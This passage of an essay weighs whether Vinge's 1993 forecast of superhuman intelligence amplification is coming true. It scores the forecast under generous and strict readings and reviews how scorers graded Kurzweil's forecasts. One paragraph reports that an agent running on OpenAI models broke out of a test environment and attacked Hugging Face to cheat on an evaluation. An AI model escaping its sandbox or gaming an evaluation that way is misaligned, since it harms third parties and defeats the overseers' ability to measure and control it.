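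Engelbart planned to start with programmers, and AI companies now do something similar, but the effort mainly produces a more capable model. Their programmers get more done each year, but largely because of what the model can do.

### Altman's two descriptions

On 1 May 2026, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes this and objects that OpenAI defines its long-standing goal, artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The objection is a good one. A company can pursue both aims, but a system that met this definition would be a replacement for people and could hardly count as a tool in the ordinary sense.

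How people use AI assistants is better evidence than what executives say the tools are for. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that Anthropic classified 57 per cent of Claude use as augmentation, in which the AI works with a person, and 43 per cent as automation, in which it does the task directly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the difference between handing over a task and working on it back and forth with the AI "subtle". The figures date from February 2025, before most people had agents that could work alone for hours, and they don't measure whether people working with Claude did better than Claude would have alone.

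In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 business customers, which HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises. More of the businesses valued AI for handling more work or improving service than for cutting costs. Only two reported job losses from automation, though about two-thirds had hired fewer people because of AI. One law firm found that its junior lawyers learned less once AI wrote the first drafts, so it had them correct the drafts with senior colleagues. These customers chose to buy the product and the seller interviewed them, so the results are probably biased in its favour. Still, the accounts suggest that assistants do more than replace people.

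Altman went further in a podcast interview in July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk said much the same on social media. Both made their remarks shortly after an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

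Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the agent was trying to complete a task people had given it, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. He said a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. This condition is stricter than Vinge's in one way, because a person with a good enough interface could have met Vinge's. But Jackson is right that a break-in is little evidence of general intelligence.

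Altman had already written in 2025 that the singularity "happens bit by bit". Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, on this view, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. That makes the claim very hard to refute. Even if Altman is right, his example is of machines acting on their own, which would be a success for Vinge's AI route but would not advance the amplification route.

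### Superhuman machines, ordinary users

Another view is that superhuman ability is arriving in machines rather than in people. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread, which he found "deeply surreal". The mathematicians in the thread had picked the problems and could appreciate the answers, but they had not become better at solving such problems themselves.

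One way to tell whether the ability is in the model or the user is to change the user and compare the results. If a first-year student pastes in the same problem and gets the same proof, the ability is in the model, but if only an expert can get the proof, some of it is in the expert. There is some evidence that users differ. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, while those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seem comfortable managing many agents at once and that most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. But nobody has shown that the heavier spenders produced better research.

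AI models aren't superhuman at everything either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test published on 17 November 2026, in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that score highest on Epoch's general index of capability. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can therefore solve problems that defeated professional mathematicians and still fall short on workplace tasks, which leaves people plenty to contribute for now. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a surprise like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027. If it does, people will contribute less there too, much as happened in chess.

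Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written before Apple released its Vision Pro headset, offers a more optimistic future in which each person heads a vast organisation of AI workers expert in every field. Skill would then matter less than the number and quality of a person's goals. People could get far more done, but running a company full of brilliant engineers does not make someone a brilliant engineer. The essay seems to accept this, since it argues that people will probably need some closer fusion with AI to keep up with it. It expresses hope that devices worn outside the body will suffice, and allows that a breakthrough in interface design might be enough. On its account, amplification in Vinge's sense has not yet happened.

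### Enhancing people directly

Some advocates of human enhancement think amplification has hardly been tried. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI-safety researcher, published an overview of "strong" methods for producing many people who are extremely good at solving hard problems. These include choosing or editing the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos, editing genes in adult brains, transplanting extra neurons, and linking brains to computers or to one another through very large numbers of connections. He favoured the genetic changes made before birth, but he labelled the numbers in his comparison table as made up.

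Most of these methods belong to the biological route on Vinge's list, not the interface route. They also have the advantage Vinge claimed for amplification, because someone can copy gene variants that are common among clever people without understanding how a brain works. But there is no evidence of large gains. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among a couple's embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would add only about 2.5 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen's hopes rest on much stronger techniques that nobody has yet used to make a person more intelligent.

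Yudkowsky now argues for enhancing humans too, although he once compared it to inflating a bird to the size of a 747, which he thought harder than building the plane from scratch. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, so he wants governments to stop its development. That could allow time to make some people much more intelligent, and they might then work out how to build AI safely. His argument depends on the halt lasting long enough and on amplification being safer than AI, which Vinge had hoped for and then doubted. It doesn't depend on Vinge's claim that amplification is easier.

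The time needed depends on the method. Changes to an adult's brain might take effect within months if anyone knew how to make them. Changes before birth would take about two decades to produce a working scientist, and a child conceived in December 2026 would be only three years old when Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030.

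## Why do scorers of vague technology forecasts disagree?

Vinge gave scorers a single, loosely worded forecast about interfaces, while Ray Kurzweil gave them hundreds of forecasts, most for a specific year. Several people have graded the same batch of Kurzweil's forecasts, and their grades differ widely. Because they all graded forecasts from the same book, most of the difference must come from how they scored them.

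### Marks from 7 to 94 per cent

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* were wrong. Kurzweil replied that seven was a selective sample, since he had made 108. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Of the other six, he called three partially correct, two about ten years off and one just wrong, though he said that one was tongue in cheek. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie calculated a success rate of at least 94.4 per cent from Kurzweil's count.

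By October the count had changed to 147 forecasts for 2009 from the same book (Kurzweil, 2010, *How My Predictions Are Faring*). Kurzweil marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gave him 127 out of 147, or 86 per cent.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked outside volunteers to rate them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent.

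In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019. 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. They rated about 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 50 per cent false, and could not decide on about 10 per cent.

The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest mark, 7 per cent. He scored the accuracy of a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure.

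| Scorer | Forecasts for | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Various years | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

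Luu's figure is not directly comparable with the others because he graded a different list, but the four rows for 2009 all concern the same book and year. Lenient dates don't explain much of the difference between those four rows, since near misses account for only 8 of the 86 points in Kurzweil's October score. He marked 78 per cent of his forecasts entirely correct, almost twice the share that the nine volunteers thought even weakly true.

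### Splitting and joining

To calculate a percentage score, scorers must first decide how many forecasts a text contains, and the text doesn't settle this. Kurzweil's own count of the forecasts in his book rose from 108 to 147 in nine months, though the book hadn't changed. The most likely reason is that he divided the text into smaller claims the second time. He rated only 25 of the 39 added forecasts as right or essentially right, so his score fell by eight percentage points.

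How scorers divide a forecast into separate claims matters most when one part of a sentence is bold and the other is safe. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two for a passage whose only interesting claim failed. Another reader defended the separate marks because "A, though B" asserts both A and B. This is logically correct, but anyone who forecasts intelligent roads mainly for long journeys already expects conventional roads elsewhere, so the second half adds almost no information.

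Scorers can also disagree about how to count claims that depend on one another. Suppose a forecaster makes two groups of four claims, and the last three claims in each group depend on the first. One group comes true and the other fails. Someone who counts every claim gets four out of eight, or 50 per cent. Someone who counts each success separately but all the failures as one mistake gets four out of five, or 80 per cent. One of Armstrong's readers suspected that Kurzweil might have counted this way, though there is no proof that he did.

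Scorers who agree on how to divide a text into forecasts still have to decide how to mark a forecast that is partly right. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong picked ten of Kurzweil's forecasts at random and judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, with one he couldn't classify. A reader scored the same ten and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 per cent. The reader thought they differed mainly because Armstrong would give "weakly true" when most of a forecast was solid, whereas he had required every part to be basically right. For example, he marked a three-sentence forecast about the economy false because he thought the first sentence was true, the second probably false and the third surely false after the financial crisis. He added that marking each sentence separately would have raised Kurzweil's score.

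Scorers who agree on every fact can still give very different scores if one marks a forecast part by part and another requires the whole forecast to be right. If each forecast has three independent parts, and each part has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the first scorer would give the forecaster about 70 per cent and the second about 34 per cent.

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when a forecast describes a connected picture of the future, which fails if an essential part is missing. It makes less sense when a forecast lists separate developments in one sentence.

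### What "is" and "common" mean

One of Armstrong's readers observed that "X is Y" in a forecast could mean that X is always, usually, commonly or sometimes Y, or was Y at least once. Kurzweil forecast computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. A few companies had made such displays by 2009 and some American soldiers had used them. Kurzweil marked the forecast correct and pointed out that he had never called the displays common, and he is right on the "at least once" reading.

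Kurzweil's forecast used the word "common" for three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of one another. In January 2010 he defended this by saying that many, if not most, semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, citing a market survey's projection that even in 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. By October Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to most chips for image sensors and for microscopic mechanical devices, but he still counted the forecast as true.

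Kurzweil's defence of his forecast that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" includes a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Most people would say that a phone in a pocket is no more embedded in the jacket than a wallet is. He also mentions better examples, such as a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole, but they were novelties. The forecast required computers that were both common and embedded, and none of these examples meets both conditions.

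Some of the 2019 ratings also show scorers disagreeing over small words. Armstrong measured disagreement about each statement by the standard deviation of its ratings. This is 0 when every scorer gives the same rating, about 1.4 when the ratings spread evenly over all five options, and 2 when half the scorers say "true" and half say "false". The average over the 105 statements was 0.97. Ten scorers would produce about that figure if five said "false", three "weakly false", one "cannot decide" and one "weakly true", so the typical disagreement was mostly about degree.

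The statement that divided scorers most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, was that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Ten scorers would disagree that much if three said "true", two "weakly true", one "cannot decide" and four "false". The scorers probably had different students in mind. A university student who forgets her laptop can use her phone, but a child in a poor household with one shared phone has a serious problem. The forecast that electronic devices would have "fully replaced" spinning disks and other electromechanical devices had the next highest standard deviation, 1.6. By 2019 most new phones and many laptops had no spinning disk, but data centres still used millions of them. A scorer who reads "fully" literally has to mark this forecast false, while one who asks whether Kurzweil predicted the direction of change might mark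 it weakly true.

All 34 volunteers agreed completely on only five statements, and they marked all five false. One was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch, covering the whole body, would be widely available. Another was that people would often prefer virtual sex even with a partner nearby. The volunteers agreed on these because they are false however one reads "widely" or "often". The average of 0.97 therefore understates how much scorers disagree about forecasts that came close to being true.

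### Near misses

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes total $20,000 and will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil later made a film in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but asks whose vision of the future would have been right, and says that Kapor was not predicting 2033. According to Kurzweil, critics tell him that the things he predicts are decades or centuries away, or will never happen, and then call him wrong when they arrive a few years late.

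Counting a late forecast as essentially correct is reasonable if the dispute is between "soon" and "never", but not if anybody was relying on the date. Kurzweil says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that a company that built its plans around widespread speech translation or self-driving cars by 2009 could have gone under waiting for them.

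The size of a miss also depends on whether scorers measure it in years or in speed. Kurzweil forecast that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. IBM was building a machine that fast for 2012, so he considered himself a few years out, while a critic called the forecast "laughably wrong". Both judgments have some merit, because supercomputer speeds were growing so quickly that a forecast only a few years out could also be far too high. According to Kurzweil, the IBM machine would run nearly eight times as fast as the computer that was the world's fastest in late 2010.

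Allowing leeway on dates doesn't help a scorer when the forecast date keeps moving. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu found that Kurzweil was still making the forecast in 2016, but for 2029. The date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years, so a scorer who always allowed "a few more years" would never have a reason to mark the forecast wrong.

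A scorer could deal with this by deciding beforehand how late a forecast may be, in proportion to its length. If the allowance were a fifth, a ten-year forecast could be two years late and Kurzweil's 27-year bet about the Turing test could be five, so success in 2033 would count. The supercomputer and life-expectancy forecasts would fail. A fifth is arbitrary, but the scorer would at least have chosen it without knowing which forecasts it would help.

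Giving credit to forecasts that come true slightly late can reward an accident. Volunteers who judged Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 rejected his predictions that most meetings, and most dealings between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. A year later both were true in many places for a time, but the cause was the pandemic, not the improvements in technology that Kurzweil had described.

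### What scorers know and what they want

The reader who gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 per cent was about to mark another of the ten forecasts false when he found that Armstrong had linked to a newspaper article about the technology, which he hadn't known existed. This kind of ignorance is likely to make volunteers mark true forecasts false more often than it makes them mark false ones true, because it's much easier to be unaware of a product that a few thousand people own than to believe in one that nobody has made.

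Kurzweil may make the opposite mistake. He follows inventions closely and knows about prototypes that most people have never heard of, so he may overestimate how far they have spread, as he apparently did with three-dimensional chips. One of Armstrong's readers suggested testing how much each kind of error matters by showing volunteers Kurzweil's evidence after they had given their ratings and seeing how many they changed.

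Kurzweil also had a lot to gain from a high score. His books, his speaking fees and Singularity University, which he had co-founded and which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, all depended on his reputation as a forecaster. IEEE Spectrum noted that he complained of "myopic interpretations" when critics took his words literally, but relied on the exact wording when that helped him. He wanted scorers to read "embedded" loosely in his forecast about clothing, but to notice that he had never written "common" in his forecast about displays on the eye.

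After assessing Kurzweil's forecasts himself, Armstrong read Kurzweil's self-assessment and thought Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong said Kurzweil might have done this deliberately or through hindsight bias, or might have meant something different from what he wrote. Other readers can't tell which, because an honest author who remembers what he meant and a dishonest one could both score themselves much higher than a stranger would.

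Critics have motives too. A commenter on Armstrong's results accused the volunteers of defensive pessimism, since people who expect little avoid disappointment and don't look foolish in front of their friends. Kurzweil accused critics of picking out his failures, and says one of them listed three accurate forecasts and five false ones but left out nearly all of his other successes. His reply to Rennie's article emphasized the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted by mistake after Rennie checked the text, so part of their dispute was about a word Rennie never wrote.

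Critics can bias a score by choosing which forecasts to include, but that can't explain Armstrong's results. His volunteers rated statements from the whole account of 2009, including the successes, and had no financial stake in the outcome. They gave marks between 30 and 42 per cent, while the forecaster gave himself 86, so it is reasonable to think the true figure is closer to the volunteers' marks, though perhaps a little higher because they hadn't heard of some of the products.

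### How much is a hit worth?

Even a correct percentage is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. Of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, the volunteers rated "the human underclass continues as an issue" the most accurate. Armstrong defended Kurzweil on this one because some people in 1999 expected technology to abolish poverty, but it was still a fairly safe forecast. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 per cent, and attributed this mainly to very conservative forecasts and to betting against other people's bad ones.

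Information theory can measure how difficult a forecast was. Learning that an event happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it had beforehand. Suppose that, when it was made, a forecast had a 95 per cent chance of coming true on a generous reading and a 10 per cent chance on a strict one. A hit conveys log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, on the generous reading and log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, on the strict one. About 45 independent generous hits convey as much information as one strict hit, because the chance of 45 such forecasts all coming true is also about 10 per cent.

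The same figures show how much a hit should raise our opinion of the forecaster. Suppose we think a forecaster is equally likely to have real foresight, and so be certain to be right, or to know no more than other people. A hit on the generous reading raises the probability of real foresight from 50 per cent to 51, while a hit on the strict reading raises it to 91.

Unlike a hit, a miss conveys less information on the strict reading of a forecast (0.15 bits, because almost everybody expected it) than on the generous reading (4.3 bits, which should embarrass the forecaster). A scorer may use either reading, as long as the same one determines both whether the forecast came true and how much credit it gets. People often use the generous reading to decide that a forecast came true, then the strict one to decide how impressive that was.

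Rennie found a case in which a forecast conveys no information if it is read generously. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, and a defender could say that smartphones and tablets fulfilled this. The BlackBerry smartphone had come out in 2002, as IEEE Spectrum pointed out, and many people in the audience may have had a similar device in their pockets. If smartphones count, the forecast was already true when Kurzweil made it, so its probability was 1 and the hit conveys 0 bits.

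Rennie made a milder objection to Kurzweil's most celebrated success, his forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) of portable computers connected to international networks of libraries and databases. French households had been getting free terminals for the Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 they were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In the United States, about 750,000 people subscribed to online services. The idea was therefore not original, but Minitel's existence didn't make a worldwide, portable version certain. A well-informed person in 1990 might have given it a probability of perhaps 40 per cent, in which case the hit would score 1.3 bits, a respectable result but much less than the praise for it suggests.

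This method's weak point is that nobody recorded at the time how likely each forecast seemed. Armstrong thought that even a 30 per cent success rate was much better than chance, but when readers asked how he had calculated chance, he said that the forecasts were too varied for a base rate and that this was his subjective impression. Hindsight makes the probabilities harder to estimate now, since whatever has happened comes to seem obvious. One reader, who had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, remembered marking in the margins whether he agreed with each forecast. A few hundred copies marked like that would be a better baseline than anything a scorer can reconstruct today.

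### The case for generous scoring

Forecasters have to describe future things in the words of their own time. When Kurzweil wrote "personal computers" in the 1990s, he meant devices that would make phone calls, access the web and give directions. He rightly objects to critics who count only what shops now sell as personal computers. A scorer who insisted that a phone is not a computer would mark him wrong about one of the things he foresaw most clearly. A similarly literal scorer would mark Licklider wrong because nobody built anything called a "thinking center", even though networks of computers that do the work of libraries are now common.

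Misunderstanding a forecast lowers its score more often than it raises it. A reader who takes a forecast to mean something its author never intended is in effect grading a random claim about the future, and most random claims are false. Interpreting forecasts with some charity only corrects for this bias.

Strict scoring can favor cautious forecasters over more useful ones. A forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only that local roads will remain conventional. *Megatrends*, by the writer John Naisbitt, was too vague for Luu to give it a percentage score, and the one concrete forecast he found in it was wrong. Yet when Luu read it for its general picture, such as the move from an industrial to an information society, he thought it was more accurate than most of the other futurists' work he examined, though he warned that a vague forecast is much easier to make roughly right than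 a precise one. Someone who read Naisbitt in 1982 might still have been better prepared for the following decades than someone who read a list of precise, cautious and correct statements.

Scorers need to limit their generosity, and one way to find the limit is to read the opposite forecast just as generously. If a sceptic had said in 1999 that people would carry their computers and not wear them, a phone in a jacket pocket would, on any normal reading, make the sceptic right. If it also makes Kurzweil right about computers in clothing, the reading is too loose to distinguish between two people who disagreed. A generous reading of his "personal computers" passes the same test, because a 1999 forecast that most people would go on using desktop machines would clearly have been wrong.

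### Better ways to score

It is best to settle these questions before anyone knows whether the forecast came true. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, recommends the clairvoyance test. A forecast passes if someone who could see the future perfectly, but couldn't ask what the forecaster meant, would be able to say whether it came true.

Tetlock's example of a failure is a 2007 remark by Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, that there was no chance of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". People have laughed at this ever since, but Ballmer went on to guess that Apple might get 2 or 3 per cent of the 1.3 billion phones of all kinds sold each year. Six years later it had about 6 per cent, so his guess was a bad underestimate but not an absurd one. To judge the forecast, even a clairvoyant would have needed to ask him what he meant by "significant"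 and "market".

Kurzweil's forecast about clothing would need similar work. A version that passes might say that on 31 December 2009 at least one American adult in ten will own a garment with a processor fixed into it, according to a particular survey. Devices carried in pockets would not count, and scorers would not have to argue about what "commonly" means. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor comes close to this standard because the two men negotiated detailed rules for the test. Under those rules, Kurzweil accepts that he would lose in 2033, even though he claims the moral victory.

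Precise criteria can miss the point of a forecast. Somebody who had written "more than half of business meetings will take place by video in 2020" might have been right because of the pandemic, without any insight into technology. Most forecasters who care about this therefore write several questions on one subject, so that a fluke on one matters less.

Criteria written in advance can't help with old forecasts such as Vinge's, so the best available remedy is to use several scorers and hide as much as possible from them. Armstrong's volunteers knew they were grading Kurzweil, and some probably had opinions about him. A blind version would remove his name and mix his statements with a few direct opposites and with statements other people made in the same year. The marks for the other people's statements would also provide the baseline that Armstrong lacked. Blinding can't be perfect, because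 anyone who follows the subject would recognise a forecast about nanobots in the brain as his.

Different scorers will reach different answers, and publishing the range is more informative than publishing only an average. Outside scorers put the accuracy of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 at between 30 and 42 per cent, while he put it at 86. Neither group of volunteers could decide about more than 10 per cent of the statements. Much of the gap comes from what people mean by words such as "common" and "embedded", and a single average would hide this. Where a forecast has two defensible readings, a scorer can report a verdict on each, along with how likely each was to come true when the forecast was made.

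Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, tried to make forecasts that he couldn't reinterpret later. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel. He gave each item a date by which it would happen, a date before which it would not, or a label meaning not before 2050. He has published a scorecard every New Year's Day since. One forecast says that no American, however rich, will be able to buy a flying car before 2036. If an American buys one in 2031, scorers can mark the forecast wrong without asking Brooks what he meant.

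Brooks often forecast that something would not happen yet, which is often the easy side of a technology forecast, so he earns very few bits when a flying car fails to appear in 2026. Dates don't remove all the ambiguity either. He forecast that the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted ChatGPT and similar systems as that next big thing. They arrived on schedule, but they are many-layered neural networks, so a strict scorer would count them as deep learning rather than something beyond it. Brooks scored his own forecasts, as Kurzweil had, but anyone who disagrees can check his verdict against the wording and dates he published in 2018.

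## How does Vinge's forecast score under generous and strict readings?

In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks marks a forecast only once it is clear whether it was right. In his notation, Vinge's forecast would read "no earlier than 2005, by 2030". The first half can be marked correct, because nobody had created superhuman intelligence before 2005. The second half stays open until the end of 2030.

### Rules for the scoring

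The ratings below use the scale on which Armstrong's volunteers graded Kurzweil's forecasts, from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). Armstrong's instructions for grading the 2009 forecasts suit the strict reading, and those for 2019 suit the generous one. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covered 2009, told volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether somebody who believed the forecast in 1999 could have profited from it. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to follow their intuition where the words were ambiguous. Both told them to judge accuracy and ignore triviality, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true.

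Here, a claim that has not come true but is not yet due gets a 3. The table marks it "open" to distinguish it from the 3 that a volunteer gives to a badly worded sentence.

"May become" also needs a rule. Taken literally, Vinge's sentence about interfaces fails only if somebody proves that superhuman users are impossible, which is unlikely to happen by 2030. A strictly literal scorer would therefore have to rate the condition and the endpoint 1, but those ratings would convey no information because the claim could hardly have failed. Reading the sentence as a promise would be the opposite mistake. Vinge may have meant something in between, perhaps a one-in-four chance, but a single outcome can't show whether such a forecast was good. The ratings below still treat "may become" as "will become", because people have that claim in mind when they say the forecast came true.

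Even a generous reading of Vinge should at least describe something he would have recognised. Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives the example of people who credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin. Fuller had said that the world would adopt a realistic accounting system for wealth, which he thought was really energy. His admirers made the connection because Bitcoin miners use energy, although Bitcoin has almost none of the properties Fuller described.

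### The six ratings

On the generous reading, Vinge's trend is true if people with today's tools do intellectual work better than people with the tools of 1993. The comparison of web searchers with library users showed that they do, so the trend scores 1. The strict reading takes literally his claim that *every* improvement in access to information raises intelligence, without his qualifier "in some sense". Most of the pooled experiments support this claim, but one group of experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, and novices in a biology laboratory gained nothing measurable, so the trend scores 2.

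Vinge's condition is that interfaces become intimate. On the generous reading, they are intimate if people keep a computer within reach all day and can talk to it in ordinary language, so the rating is 1. The strict reading has two parts. Information access must be as fast as memory, a goal Vinge set himself in 2011, and the person and the tool together must do better than either alone. A spoken question and answer still takes about five seconds, compared with about one for memory, and in most experiments the person and tool together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither part has been met, but there are four years left, so the rating is 3 (open).

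On the generous reading, Vinge's endpoint is met if a person with an assistant can produce better answers than the most capable unaided people in many fields, whether the person or the assistant does the thinking. AI models have outscored specialists on science questions and solved open problems in mathematics, but in November 2026 none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The endpoint therefore scores a 2. This criterion is about as generous as one can be, since the same evidence would also bear out a 1993 forecast that machines would overtake their users.

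The strict reading requires ordinary users to contribute something themselves and, with the tool, to surpass the best people of 1993 across intellectual fields. No study has found that they do. The forecast scores a 3 (open) on this reading.

Vinge called amplification "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI. The generous scorer gives a 3, because companies spent far more on AI and nobody can test how the two would have compared with equal budgets. The strict scorer compares their progress so far. Machines have improved quickly without anyone working out what people are, while implants have not made a healthy person more capable. The rating is 4 rather than 5 because neither approach has reached superhumanity and money may explain part of the difference.

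The date also gets a 2 on the generous reading of the endpoint, because users would then have become superhuman in the past few years, well inside the window. On the strict reading, it gets a 3 (open), because superhuman users have until the end of 2030 to appear.

**The Ph.D. and the workstation.** Vinge claimed that in 1993 a Ph.D. with a workstation could probably get the maximum on any written intelligence test. On the generous reading, the team only had to score at or near the top of most ordinary tests. That is plausible, so the claim gets a 2. The strict reading requires a perfect score on every test, so one lost mark would refute it. Software of the time would have helped greatly with arithmetic and vocabulary, but not much with puzzles about shapes unless the owner wrote a program to solve them. With no trial to go on, 4 seems fair. Better scores with a modern assistant don't count,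 since Vinge wrote "even now".

| Claim | Generous reading | Rating | Strict reading | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Better work than with 1993 tools | 1 | Every improvement in access helps | 2 | Large average gains, some exceptions |
| Condition | Always at hand, ordinary language | 1 | As fast as memory, and better than either partner alone | 3 (open) | Five seconds against one; partnerships usually trail the better member |
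| Endpoint | User can deliver superhuman answers | 2 | User contributes and surpasses the best people of 1993 | 3 (open) | Superhuman results in some fields, mostly the machine's |
| Comparison | Amplification easier for equal money | 3 | Amplification further along | 4 | AI has advanced faster |
| Date | Generous endpoint reached 2005–2030 | 2 | Strict endpoint reached by end of 2030 | 3 (open) | Four years left |
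| Ph.D. with workstation | Near the top of most tests | 2 | Perfect on every test | 4 | No trial |
| **Average** | | **1.8** | | **3.2** | |

The generous scorer rates five of the six claims true or weakly true, and the strict scorer rates only one that way. An average would treat an undecided claim the same as a half-right one, so the strict result is better reported as one claim mostly right, two mostly wrong and three undecided. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* likewise lists the share of "cannot decide" answers for each statement next to its average rating.

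### What the 2030 date covers

It would be unfair to mark Vinge's forecast false because March 2023 has passed. In his March 1993 talk, he said he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years", but he then named 2005 and 2030 to be more specific, and those dates replace the round number.

Some scorers would allow Vinge longer. Armstrong gave Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts two extra years, which would give Vinge until the end of 2032. The proportional allowance suggested earlier, a fifth of a forecast's length, would give him until about the middle of 2038, since his window ends nearly 38 years after the talk. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* is stricter about plain dates. In its example, a 1999 forecast of a great pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Vinge's "I'll be surprised"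 is softer than "in" but more definite than "around", and he named a last year.

Vinge's forecast could still be likely to succeed after 22 of its 26 years have passed without the event. Suppose he meant a 90 per cent chance that the event would fall within the window, spread evenly over the years, with a 5 per cent chance that it would come earlier and a 5 per cent chance that it would come later or never. If it has not happened by the end of 2026, the four remaining years account for 0.9 × 4/26, or about 14 per cent, of the original probability, compared with 5 per cent for later or never. Someone who had learned nothing else since 1993 should then put the chance of success by 2030 at about 73 per cent.

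But what we have learned about interfaces since 1993 points the other way. Neuralink hopes to put its device into a healthy person by 2030, which would leave almost no time for that person to become superhuman. The calculation also covers all four of Vinge's routes, not only interfaces.

Vinge's window probably suited machine intelligence better than intelligence amplification from the start. He reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a human brain. That gives 2002 to 2032, very close to Vinge's own window. Vinge doesn't say he took his dates from Moravec, but he did base them on the trend in hardware. The speed of a computer is a poor guide to when a person will be able to use it as easily as their own memory.

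A reading can also be so generous about what counts as superhuman that Vinge's date fails. If scoring near the top of every intelligence test with a computer's help were enough, then by Vinge's own account the event had happened by 1993, twelve years too early. For the date to be right, the bar has to be higher than what a person could already do with a good workstation.

### Adding the seven projects

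Vinge's list of seven projects for computer science departments looks remarkably good today, and it is tempting to count it. But he proposed these projects and did not predict them. If nobody had ever let a human and a computer play chess as a team, he would not have been wrong, only ignored. To score the list at all, a scorer has to turn each proposal into a forecast that someone would do it with some success:

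| Project | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| People steering a computer's search | Players of Foldit, a 2008 online game, guide a program looking for the shape a protein folds into | 1 |
| Merging human taste with machine graphics | Image generators draw what a user describes, though often with little back and forth | 2 |
| Human and computer chess teams | Tournaments from 1998 onwards | 1 |
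| Computing away from the desk | Smartphones | 1 |
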